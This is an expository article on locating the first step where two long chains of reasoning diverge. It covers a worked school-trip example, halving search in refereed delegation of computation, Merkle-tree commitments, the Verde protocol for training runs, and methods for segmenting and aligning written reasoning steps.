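# Finding the First Step Where Two Long Chains of Reasoning Diverge

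## What it means for two chains of reasoning to part ways

Finding where two arguments part ways is a way of checking reasoning that is too long to check in full. It applies when two people, two language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) or two runs of one model work on the same question, write out their reasoning and reach conflicting conclusions. At least one of the conclusions is wrong. Reading both arguments in full would usually show which, but that is slow, so the method is to find the place where the two stop agreeing and have the checker examine it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the idea an influential form, proposing that two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable human. It described how a dispute over a long calculation can be halved repeatedly until the two sides differ over a single step.

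A chain is a written sequence of reasoning steps that ends in a conclusion, such as a derivation, a proof, a plan, or the working a model writes before it answers. A step is the smallest unit of a chain that someone can check on its own, given what comes before it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) aim for steps that each hold one logical operation, one factual assertion or one calculation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, and that is about the right size. The state at a given step is everything the chain has established so far that later steps may use. The judge is the person or weaker model that settles the dispute once someone has located it.

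Checking every step of two n-step chains takes 2n checks, and each check is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematics experts to grade every step of 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step, including reviews. At that rate, a judge would need about five hours to check two solutions of average length. The annotators for *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had doctoral-level mathematics and only had to find the first mistake in each solution, but they grew hesitant when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. A judge facing two conflicting chains on an open question has no reference solution and may have time for only three checks, or just one.

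### One problem, two solutions

Suppose five classes of 24 pupils go on a school trip to a museum, and two adults accompany each class. Each bus seats 50 and costs £400. Museum tickets cost £5 per pupil, and the adults enter free. What does the trip cost?

| Step | Chain A | Chain B | First appearance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 5 classes of 24 pupils. | Each of the five classes has 24 pupils. | a difference in wording |
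| 2 | 5 × 24 = 120 pupils. | 5 × 25 = 125, less 5, is 120 pupils. | a difference in method |
| 3 | Two adults per class makes 10 adults. | Two adults per class makes 10 adults, or one for every 10 pupils. | an error |
| 4 | 120 + 10 = 130 people. | 120 + 10 = 140 people. | an incompatible claim |
| 5 | 130 people need 3 buses. | 140 people need 3 buses. | |
| 6 | 3 × £400 = £1,200 for buses. | 3 × £400 = £1,200 for buses. | |
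| 7 | Tickets for 120 pupils cost £600. | Tickets for 120 pupils cost £600 and for 10 adults £50, so £650. | a step that decides the answer |
| 8 | The trip costs £1,800. | The trip costs £1,850. | |

Chain A is right throughout. In chain B things go wrong three times, and each time means something different.

A chain's first error is its earliest wrong step, whether or not another chain contradicts it. In chain B this is step 3, which gives one adult for every 10 pupils. With 120 pupils and 10 adults, there is one for every 12. Comparing the two chains would not reveal this error because chain A doesn't mention the ratio. The error does no harm because no later step depends on it.

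Researchers single out the first error because later steps are hard to call right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a solver gets x = 2 where x = 3 is correct, the algebra that follows can be valid and still rest on a wrong number. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by labelling prefixes, where a prefix is the question plus the first t steps. The label y(t) is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it does not. Then y(t+1) ≥ y(t), because adding steps to a faulty argument cannot remove the fault. Chain B has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which change only once, at the first error.

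The first divergent step is the earliest step at which two chains assert incompatible things after agreeing on everything that step relies on. Here it is step 4, where both chains have 120 pupils and 10 adults but get different sums. Requiring prior agreement separates a dispute from its consequences. The totals in step 8 are also incompatible, but only because the ticket costs in step 7 already were. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) make a similar distinction in *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast arguments about the risks of AI. They call a divergence derivative if it would disappear once the two sides had settled another one, and root if it stands on its own.

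Unlike the error labels, agreement between the chains can change back and forth from step to step. Their claims conflict in step 4, match in steps 5 and 6 on the number and price of buses, and conflict again in step 7. A halving search needs a more stable signal, which is one reason to run it on recorded states.

Correcting the mistaken 140 in chain B to 130 would still give £1,850, because 130 people and 140 people both need three buses. The wrong answer comes from the £50 for adult tickets in step 7. That makes step 7 the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would change the final outcome.

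*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally for failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if Z drops from 1 to 0 when the action at t is replaced with a correct one, earlier actions stay the same, and later actions adjust. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts. Whether an error is decisive can depend on how the later actions adjust. In the paper's definition, they change so as to ensure correctness. Read generously, that would repair the ticket mistake as well, so correcting step 4 would seem to rescue chain B. In the school trip example, the later steps only redo their arithmetic with the new number.

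A failed chain may have no decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) takes the earliest step whose correction alone turns failure into success, if there is one. Suppose the writer of chain B had also misread the price of a bus as £410. Correcting only the bus price or only the tickets would then leave the total wrong. For such cases, *FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive step set, the smallest group of steps whose correction restores the right outcome. Here it would be steps 6 and 7.

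I built the example so that all five places fall on different steps. In real chains some of them often coincide, but they differ often enough to matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, re-examined 88 of the failed runs in which human annotators had marked the decisive step, and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The fault and the marked step coincided in 40 runs. In 37 the fault came earlier, typically because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step acted on it. In the other 11 it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error and then failed for another reason. The exact split is uncertain because a language model did the new annotation and the study reports no human agreement figures.

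### Different routes and real disputes

The differences in steps 1 and 2 are harmless. Two claims conflict only if they cannot both be true, and 5 × 24 and 5 × 25 − 5 both equal 120. A judge who checked step 2 would find no error in either chain, so the check would be wasted.

A search for the first difference between two texts can easily mistake a difference in approach for a contradiction. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) measured disagreement between models token by token (a token is a word or word fragment). The sharpest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way into the text and had mostly disappeared by 20%. The paper attributes this pattern to models choosing a strategy in those early tokens. If so, the first visible difference will often be a choice of approach, well before either text makes a claim that contradicts the other.

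Both approaches can be good. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges solutions from several models into one graph, includes one case with two independent calculations of the same answer and another in which some solutions support the answer directly and others eliminate the alternatives. There is also weak evidence that reaching the same conclusion by different routes is a good sign, although it is based on agreement among human annotators, who can agree and be wrong. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorted 600 cases by whether the reasoning was similar and whether the conclusions agreed. The annotators disagreed with one another least (0.351 on a scale from 0 to 1) where the reasoning differed and the conclusions matched, and most (0.782) where similar reasoning led to different conclusions.

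### What a ruling on the disputed step establishes

Suppose the judge checks step 4, adds 120 and 10, and gets 130. That refutes a step of chain B, but it does not prove that the trip costs £1,800, because chain A might still go wrong later. If chain A's last line had been £1,900, the judge would have ruled the same way on step 4.

The ruling also doesn't prove that chain B's conclusion is false. People and models often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set. The models that wrote those solutions are now old, but stronger models also make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected physics solutions from three much stronger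 models, and 24 of the 154 with correct answers contained a reasoning error.

The judge also has to work out the step itself rather than pick the more plausible side, because two incompatible claims can both be false. If chain A had put the headcount at 135, the judge could have rejected 140 and still been left with a wrong number.

After refuting a step in one chain, the judge can infer that the other chain's conclusion is true only by assuming that at least one of the two chains is sound from beginning to end. The chain with the refuted step is not sound, so the other must be. On that assumption, the check at step 4 picks the right answer even though step 4 is not decisive. Without it, the same check can mislead. Suppose the two headcounts were swapped, so that chain A had the harmless 140 and chain B had the correct 130. The judge would correctly rule against chain A at step 4, and anyone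 who took that as a verdict on the whole dispute would wrongly accept £1,850.

### When one check is enough

One check settles the dispute when five conditions hold:

1. The chains have a common starting point: the same question, the same facts, the same meanings for the main words. Opposed conclusions often lack one. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about AI and found that the conclusions really contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about existential risk, but in only 26% of pairs about human relationships.
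2. The steps are comparable. Someone must be able to say which step in one chain corresponds to which in the other. If the writer of chain B had dealt with tickets before buses, matching the steps by number would have set a headcount against a ticket price.
3. The judge can settle the disputed step. This is harder than it sounds, even for experts. In a pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step came first.
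4. At least one chain is sound. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues graded, only 4 of the 72 by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had no incorrect step. And if both chains contain the same error, comparing them will not expose it.
5. The disagreement sits in one place. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also reached the failure in 34 of 95 failed runs. The contradictory pairs on existential risk in the podcast study had about 1.7 root divergences each, and some disagreements consist of many small differences with no single location at all.

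The fourth and fifth conditions can partly substitute for each other. If the chains differ only at a single step and in what follows from it, the difference between their answers depends on that step. A judge who doubts that either chain is flawless can then still learn a lot from one check, but won't know whether the part the chains share is right.

The methods for finding the step address different conditions. Recorded states and alignment make steps comparable. Debate is meant to reduce a dispute to a claim the judge can settle, while replaying a chain from a chosen step tests whether the outcome depends on that step. Step-level verifiers check each chain separately for errors, so they can provide evidence about whether either one is sound.

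## Halving search when every intermediate state is recorded

Two chains are easiest to compare when both are runs of the same computer program. The computer can record its full state after every step, and the program determines what the next state must be. Computer scientists developed a way to settle disputes over such runs by halving search, for customers who rent computing power from companies they do not fully trust. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a general method in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach its name.

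A customer gives the same program to several servers. If the results differ, the customer acts as referee and finds out which server to believe, without having to run the whole program. The method leads to the right result as long as at least one server is honest, meaning that it ran the program correctly and answers truthfully.

### How the search works

Suppose servers A and B run a program of 1,000,000 steps from the same starting state and report different results. The state here is everything in the machine's memory at a given moment. The search goes as follows:

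1. The referee asks both servers to commit to their state after step 500,000. Each sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the state. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so a server that has sent one cannot swap in another state later.
2. If the two hashes match, the referee asks next about step 750,000. If they differ, the referee asks about step 250,000.
3. The referee keeps halving the interval until it has two consecutive steps, with matching hashes after the first and different hashes after the second.
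4. The referee executes that one step and rules against any server whose hash does not fit the result.

Twenty rounds are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A program of a billion steps would need only 30.

The referee can save rounds by cutting the interval into more than two parts. Lerner, Amela and colleagues (2024) do this in *BitVMX*, a design for settling disputes about computations on the Bitcoin network. With n parts, a party sends n − 1 hashes per round, and the number of rounds is the logarithm of the number of steps to base n. For 2^32 steps, about 4.3 billion, they give 32 rounds with two parts, 16 with four and 8 with sixteen. The same formula gives these figures for a million steps:

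| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes per round from each party | Hashes in total from each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 16 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

On Bitcoin, each round adds transactions and waiting time, so larger messages can be worthwhile if they reduce the number of rounds. A human judge who has to make each comparison by hand would do better splitting the remaining steps into two parts each round.

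### Why the search always ends at a split

Let d(i) be 0 if the servers' states match after i steps and 1 if they differ. The servers start from the same state, so d(0) = 0, and end with different results, so d(n) = 1. If i is the last index at which d(i) = 0, then d(i+1) = 1. There is therefore always at least one pair of adjacent steps, i and i+1, where the servers go from agreeing to disagreeing.

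The search always finds two adjacent points where the states match at the first and differ at the second. It moves the lower end of the interval only to a point where the states match, and the upper end only to a point where they differ, so the two ends form such a pair once they are adjacent. This holds whether or not the states match at other points in between.

The pair the search finds may not be the first one, though. Suppose a run has eight steps, and the states differ after step 3, match again after steps 4 and 5, and differ from step 6 onwards. This can happen if the program overwrites the wrong value in memory and something else goes wrong later. The search tests step 4 and finds a match, tests step 6 and finds a difference, then tests step 5 and finds a match. It returns step 6 without ever testing step 3. The search is guaranteed to find the first split only if the states, once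 they differ, stay different until the end.

Comparing the two school-trip chains line by line runs into the same problem, because their claims match again for a while after step 4. A search that tests line 4 first ends at step 4, but one that tests line 6 first ends at step 7. Comparing states avoids this, because the state after step 6 still includes a headcount of 130 in one chain and 140 in the other. A written argument that retracts nothing keeps adding to its state, unlike a computer, which overwrites its memory.

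Any adjacent pair of states where the servers agree on the first and disagree on the second is enough to prove that a server is wrong. The program allows only one successor to the first state, so at least one of the servers is wrong, and executing the step shows which. An honest server always passes this test because it accepts only correct states, so both the earlier state and the next state it claims are correct.

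The referee has to assume that at least one server is honest. If neither is, the state they agree on may already be wrong, and the referee can rule correctly on the step and still accept a false result. A judge ruling on two written chains likewise has to assume that at least one is sound throughout.

### Committing to the whole history

In the basic search, a server commits to each intermediate state only when the referee asks about it, so a dishonest server can make up its answers as it goes. That doesn't help it against an honest opponent, but it is a problem when several servers report the same result. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, point out that a dishonest server can report the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving false hashes during the search. If the referee threw out the result along with the server, the honest servers that had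 reported it would lose too.

To prevent a server from changing its history during the search, each server must commit to all its states before the referee asks any questions. The server hashes every state, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The result is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing any state would change the root. At each stage of the search, the server reveals the two hashes from which it computed the one above, and the referee checks that they match it.

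Hash trees also let the referee find the first split. The referee compares the hashes of the two trees' left halves, then searches the right halves if they match and the left halves if they don't. Each hash covers a whole block of states, whereas the basic search compares only the state at the midpoint. In the eight-step example, the left halves cover steps 1 to 4 and differ because of step 3. The hashes for steps 1 and 2 match, so the search moves to steps 3 and 4 and finds the first difference at step 3, even though the states match again afterwards.

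*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) also makes disagreement persist, by having the client compare prefixes, meaning everything from the beginning of a history up to some point. Once two prefixes differ, all longer ones differ as well. For the histories abcde and abxyz, the client finds that the first two records match, the first four do not, and neither do the first three, so the histories split at the third record.

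Lerner and colleagues get the same effect with a chain of hashes, in which each new hash covers the previous hash and the latest step's output:

hash(i) = H(hash(i−1), output(i))

A difference at one step changes every later hash, so a party that gives a false hash for one step and the correct hash for a later one has contradicted itself. Somewhere in that range, a false hash is followed directly by a correct one, and the referee can prove the party wrong by showing that the second does not follow from the first.

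The referee must also execute the disputed step without loading the whole state, which may take up many gigabytes. A second hash tree, built over the contents of memory, makes this possible. A step reads and writes only a few words of memory, so the server sends those words and the neighbouring hashes on the path from each word to the root. For a memory of a million words, that is 20 hashes per word. The referee can then confirm that the words belong to the agreed state, execute the step and compute the new root. The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the memory size.

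The search starts only when the servers disagree, so it cannot catch two servers that conspire to report the same false result. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by using payments instead of assuming that one server is honest. Both servers receive a modest sum if their reports match. If the reports differ, the verifier runs a search, and a server that wins it receives much more. Each server therefore does better by betraying a conspiracy and telling the truth. In the paper's model, honest computation is the only stable outcome, provided the servers cannot make binding deals with each other. These payments guard against collusion, but they would not expose a mistake that both servers made in good faith.

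### One honest party against hundreds

When many servers give different results, the basic method can eliminate them one after another, or an honest server can challenge all its opponents at once. Both approaches become impractical if one attacker can pose as hundreds of servers. A knockout tournament would take far fewer rounds, but it would fail if servers lost on purpose.

The tournament is safe because each server commits to its whole history. Nehab and Teixeira put servers with the same root on one team and let any member answer for it. A dishonest member can't harm the team because the referee rejects any answer that does not match the root. With 301 participants, the honest one has to win at most nine matches. Nehab and Teixeira tested this with a calculation of household electricity bills that took 10,248,000,888 instructions. One honest machine beat 300 that cheated, and the whole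 tournament took 128 minutes on a single 48-core computer.

Hashing the state after each of those instructions would have been far too slow. The machines instead worked in four stages, first recording a hash about every 16.8 million instructions, then at shorter intervals within the disputed stretch. Even the first stage increased the running time of the calculation from 109 to 250 seconds.

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) developed the idea further in *Dave*. They write that commitments to the whole history "reveal lies instead of just liars", because each match now tests a claim, no matter who defends it. Dave is a protocol for blockchains (shared public ledgers), where an attacker may be able to delay an honest party's messages for up to a week. Missing a deadline is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, so Dave eliminates a claim only after repeated losses. Nehab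 and colleagues calculate that a dispute would end within two to five weeks for any realistic number of false claims.

### Verde: finding the disputed operation in a training run

Training a neural network is a much larger computation than these, and two honest parties may get different results. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Verde*, a protocol for customers who pay others, called trainers, to train or run a model.

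Verde first looks for the training step at which two trainers diverged. Each step processes a batch of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The state consists of the weights and some running figures kept by the training algorithm. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, which is too slow to do after every step, so the trainers save a limited number of checkpoints across the whole run. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ, and the trainers rerun only the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one, with checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds would cover a million steps.

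Saving more checkpoints takes more storage but leaves less training to rerun. If the trainers save N checkpoints per level, they rerun 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the training. For N = 20, this is under 6%, and the saved weights of the 8-billion-weight model take up a few hundred gigabytes. For N = 100, it is under 1.1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. At each level, Verde has each trainer send all its hashes at once instead of halving the interval, because the list is short, with fewer than 100 hashes.

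The next phase narrows the dispute to one operation within the training step, such as a matrix multiplication. Both trainers list the step's operations in the same order, with hashes of the numbers that go into each operation and the numbers that come out. The hash of the checkpoint is the root of a tree built over this list, so neither trainer can change its account between the two phases. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

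- If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there or how it connects to the others, the referee consults the customer's specification of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, on which both trainers agree, and sees whose version matches.
- If they disagree only about the output, the referee has to compute the operation, or split it into smaller ones and narrow the dispute further.

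Arun and colleagues estimate that settling one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed for the full training step.

All this relies on two honest trainers getting exactly the same numbers, and on ordinary hardware they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they compute at the same time, and different processors split them differently. A tiny difference in one weight changes the hash completely, so two honest trainers would appear to disagree, and the referee might convict one of them.

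Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of common operations that always add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes many entries at once but adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order, which leaves some of the processor's capacity idle. The table shows the extra running time compared with standard software.

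| Graphics processor | Model | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, 16 GB | DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 74% | 258% |
| T4, 16 GB | Llama-1B | 218% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama-1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama-8B | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

In the best training case, each run takes 1.67 times as long as usual. The customer needs at least two trainers, so their combined computing time is at least about 3.3 times that of one ordinary run, before any dispute. Proving cryptographically that the computation is correct would take far more, at least 10,000 times the original computation according to Arun and colleagues.

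However, these models were small, and RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor per trainer. Developers usually train large models on many processors at once, often at lower precision. Arun and colleagues left the multi-processor case to future work.

### What written reasoning lacks

A program determines the next state, but a written argument can continue correctly in many ways. A referee who treated different next steps as proof of a mistake would wrongly fault one of the two writers in the school trip example, who count the pupils in different ways. The referee has to check whether each writer's step follows from what came before, because sometimes both steps are valid.

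Some disputed steps have a single right answer that a judge can check, even when there is no program to run. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses such answers to help a customer choose the more accurate of two prediction models. Finding the true answer for even one case may take an expensive laboratory experiment, so two competing helpers, one of them honest, report the values the customer needs. If their reports conflict, the customer checks one disputed value and from then on relies on the helper who got it right. A judge can check a disputed sum or quotation in a written chain in the same way, but usually can't check a judgement that a plan is too risky.

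Written chains also lack an exact test for whether two states are equal. The two versions of step 1 in the school trip mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a search that compared hashes of the text would wrongly identify step 1 as the first divergence. The text also rarely contains the full state, because writers leave out some of what they rely on. The search therefore has to compare meanings. Debaters can do this by challenging each other's intermediate claims, and a language model can do it during a halving search of an agent's log, but both will sometimes get a comparison wrong.

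If two chains continue to disagree once they diverge, there is only one split to find, and a single wrong comparison sends a halving search into the half that does not contain it. Later comparisons cannot correct the error. Searching a chain of 1,000 steps takes 10 comparisons, so if each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 10 will be right only about 60% of the time.

Two runs of a language model usually differ because the software picks each word partly at random, so a second run can take a different route without making a mistake. A developer could make runs repeatable by fixing the random choices and using a library like RepOps. Verde's search could then determine whether a company had run the model it claimed, but not whether the model's reasoning was right, because the hardware can carry out every multiplication correctly while the model writes that 120 + 10 =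 140.

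## Cutting two texts into steps and aligning them

A computer run is already divided into steps, and step 500,000 of one run corresponds to step 500,000 of the other. Two written arguments share no such numbering, so someone has to decide where each step ends and which steps correspond before comparing them. A poor choice in either decision can make the chains seem to diverge where they agree, or hide the place where they do diverge.

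### Where a step ends

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) describes four ways of dividing a model's reasoning: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty as it writes, and by asking a model to divide it.

The most common rule starts a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this rule as the accepted default but acknowledges that few studies have tested it. The main support is a large set of solutions that people graded step by step, in which the breaks often seemed to separate one subgoal from the next.

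Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can also fall in the middle of a step, such as inside a piece of code, a long algebraic derivation or a list of cases. Their rule ends a step at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. For 1,920 solutions that one model wrote to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the rule produced about 154 steps per solution, averaging 85 tokens each.

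Models also differ in how often they leave a blank line, so the same rule can produce large steps for one model and small steps for another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compared splitting at blank lines, with a maximum of eight steps, against splitting at every line break. The median solution from a Mistral model had 2 steps when split at blank lines and 8 when split at line breaks, while the median for another model was 7 and 25. The blank-line rule left 14% of the Mistral model's solutions to grade-school problems with fewer than two steps, which is too few to compare.

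Another kind of rule looks for words that often open a new step, such as "first", "so" and "now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested such a rule on 545 answers to difficult science questions. The rule agreed with a language model's division for 91.5% of steps, and nearly all the other steps were too long. This shows that a rule that takes little compute can imitate a model's division, but not that the model divided the text well. Each model also needs a new list of words.

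A language model can divide a text by its content. *StepWiser* (2025) instructs a model to give each step a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one calculation, and to start a new step when the purpose changes. Some evidence suggests that models do this well. For *SafeRBench* (2025), three experts divided 200 reasoning texts by hand, and large language models reproduced their boundaries much better than smaller, specially trained models. The open model Qwen-2.5 scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of the experts' boundaries it found with the share of its own boundaries that were correct.

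However, Wang and colleagues warn that a model may divide the same long text differently each time and change its wording. A changed word could remove a real disagreement or create a false one. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses the wording problem by requiring that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly. A program can verify this by comparing the two texts character by character, but this check can't determine whether the boundaries are in the right places.

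### How the size of a step changes the result

The school trip example shows the problem with steps that are too large. If both writers had put steps 1 to 4 in one paragraph, a paragraph-based comparison would correctly find that the first paragraphs conflict. But the judge would have to read four steps instead of one, including chain B's harmless detour through 5 × 25.

A large step can also hide a dispute completely. Suppose steps 4 and 5 are combined into one step, and both chains end it by concluding that the group needs three buses. A program that compares only each step's conclusion would find agreement there, although one writer has counted 130 people and the other 140. It would not report a difference until it reached the ticket prices.

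Steps that are too small cause false alarms. If "5 × 25 = 125" is a separate step, it has no counterpart in chain A, and a program might compare it with chain A's 120 pupils. The two chains don't disagree here, because the writer of chain B is about to subtract 5.

It helps to divide both chains into steps by the same rule, then repeat the comparison with another rule. If the apparent divergence moves to a different passage, it may depend more on where the steps were cut than on the reasoning. It also helps to record where each step begins and ends in the original text, so the judge can read it in context.

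### Matching steps in order

Instead of matching steps by number, alignment methods start from how similar the steps are. Usually a model called an embedding model turns each step into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Treated as arrows, two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. The cost of matching step i of chain A with step j of chain B is then

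c(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of the two steps.

Suppose chain A has three steps, on the headcount, the buses and the tickets. Chain B has the same three, but its writer pauses after the headcount to check that nobody has been counted twice. The costs, invented for illustration, might be:

| | B1: 140 people | B2: check of the count | B3: 3 buses | B4: tickets, £650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 130 people | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
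| A2: 3 buses | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A3: tickets, £600 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Dynamic time warping finds the cheapest way through this table from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right, down or diagonally. It comes from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. Let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of aligning the first i steps of chain A with the first j steps of chain B. Then D(1, 1) = c(1, 1), and for every other cell

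D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)},

leaving out any cell outside the table. A program fills in the values row by row and then traces the cheapest path back from the last cell. Here the path matches A1 with B1 and B2, A2 with B3, and A3 with B4. Its cost is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8.

Dynamic time warping must give every step a partner, so it pairs the extra check with the headcount even though they match poorly. If chain B had skipped a step instead, the step found only in chain A would share a partner with one of its neighbours.

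The Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences, can leave a step unmatched. It adds up scores for good matches and subtracts a penalty γ for each step it skips:

H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − γ, H(i, j−1) − γ}.

Here s(i, j) is the score for matching two steps, and H is 0 along the borders of the table. The alignment ends at the cell with the highest score, and its start is found by tracing back from that cell to a zero. In the example, if the match score is the similarity minus 0.5 and the penalty is 0.2, the algorithm matches the three pairs that belong together and skips the check, for a score of 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9.

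The zero in the formula lets the algorithm drop a poorly matching beginning and start again, so it finds the stretch where the two texts match best. This method, called local alignment, suits finding a shared passage in two otherwise different texts, but it is risky for finding the first divergence, because the best stretch may come after that divergence. In a longer version of the school trip example, the algorithm might return a long calculation of bus prices that both writers did the same way and leave out the disputed headcount before it.

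*The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses alignment to measure how closely models' solutions to 180 competition problems follow human experts' solutions. The paper gives the Smith–Waterman formula, but the pseudocode in its appendix has no restart at zero and aligns the two texts from beginning to end. This is global alignment with gaps, which is safer for locating a split. The pseudocode also uses raw cosine similarity as the match score. Matching two unrelated steps with a similarity of 0.1 therefore scores better than leaving both out, so the alignment tends to pair unrelated steps. Subtracting a threshold from the similarity, as in the example above, avoids this.

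All these methods keep steps in order, so they have trouble when two texts take the same steps in a different order. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text contains the activities A, D, B, E, G and the other A, B, D, E, G. The alignment matches A, B, E and G, but counts D as missing once from each text. With a penalty of 1 for each unmatched activity, the swap gets a penalty of 2, although both texts contain the same activities.

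Lee and colleagues align steps by comparing only their labels, instead of embeddings. A language model gives each step one of 20 labels, such as "Apply Known Formula" or "Simplify Expression". This makes the alignment insensitive to wording, but it also ignores what each step claims. A step that adds 120 and 10 to get 130 would have the same label as one that adds them to get 140.

### Matching steps without regard to order

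If the order of the steps doesn't matter, a program can simply match each step with the most similar one anywhere in the other chain. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, do this to find solutions that take different approaches to the same problem. A language model first reduces each solution to a short list of step summaries. For each of the m steps in the shorter list, the program finds the lowest cost of matching it with any step in the longer list, then averages the results:

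D(A, B) = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j).

For the school trip costs above, this is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. The extra check does not count because it is in the longer chain. Leaving it out helps when a longer solution only adds detail, but the result would be just as low if the extra step were a mistake that changed the answer.

Ju and colleagues tested whether the measure could pick out the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems. A language model judged that the pair chosen by the measure used different strategies for 53% of the problems, compared with 48% for embeddings of whole summaries, 40% for embeddings of the full texts and 27% for random pairs. The improvement over whole summaries is small, and even the best method failed on almost half the problems.

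The test measures variety, though, which is not much help in locating a dispute. The average is a single number for the whole pair, so it doesn't show where the chains diverge. The individual values would show which steps lack a good match, but without the order of the steps they wouldn't show which disagreement came first. In the same study, a model examined the solutions to 1,600 problems and judged that for 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy. Chains that share a strategy are much easier to match step by step.

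The table shows how the methods treat extra and reordered steps. A step that one writer skips is an extra step in the other chain.

| Method | Extra step in one chain | Two steps in swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | Shares a partner with a neighbouring step, often a poor match | At least one gets a poor partner |
| Smith–Waterman | Stays unmatched for a penalty, or lies outside the matched stretch | Usually one matches and the other stays unmatched |
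| Activity labels with gaps | Stays unmatched at a cost of 1 | One matches, the other stays unmatched in both chains at a cost of 2 |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | Ignored in the longer chain; gets the closest match if it is in the shorter one | Both match as usual |

### Finding the cut in a row of similarities

Once the steps have partners, a program can look for the point where the chains stop resembling each other. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Semantic Branching*, do this to help a model produce new solutions when its first attempts disagree. They align two solutions by dynamic time warping and give each step i of chain A a number sᵢ, its similarity to its closest partner on the path. For every possible cut after step k in a chain of m steps, they then calculate

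J(k) = (√(k(m − k)) / m) × (mean similarity up to step k − mean similarity after step k).

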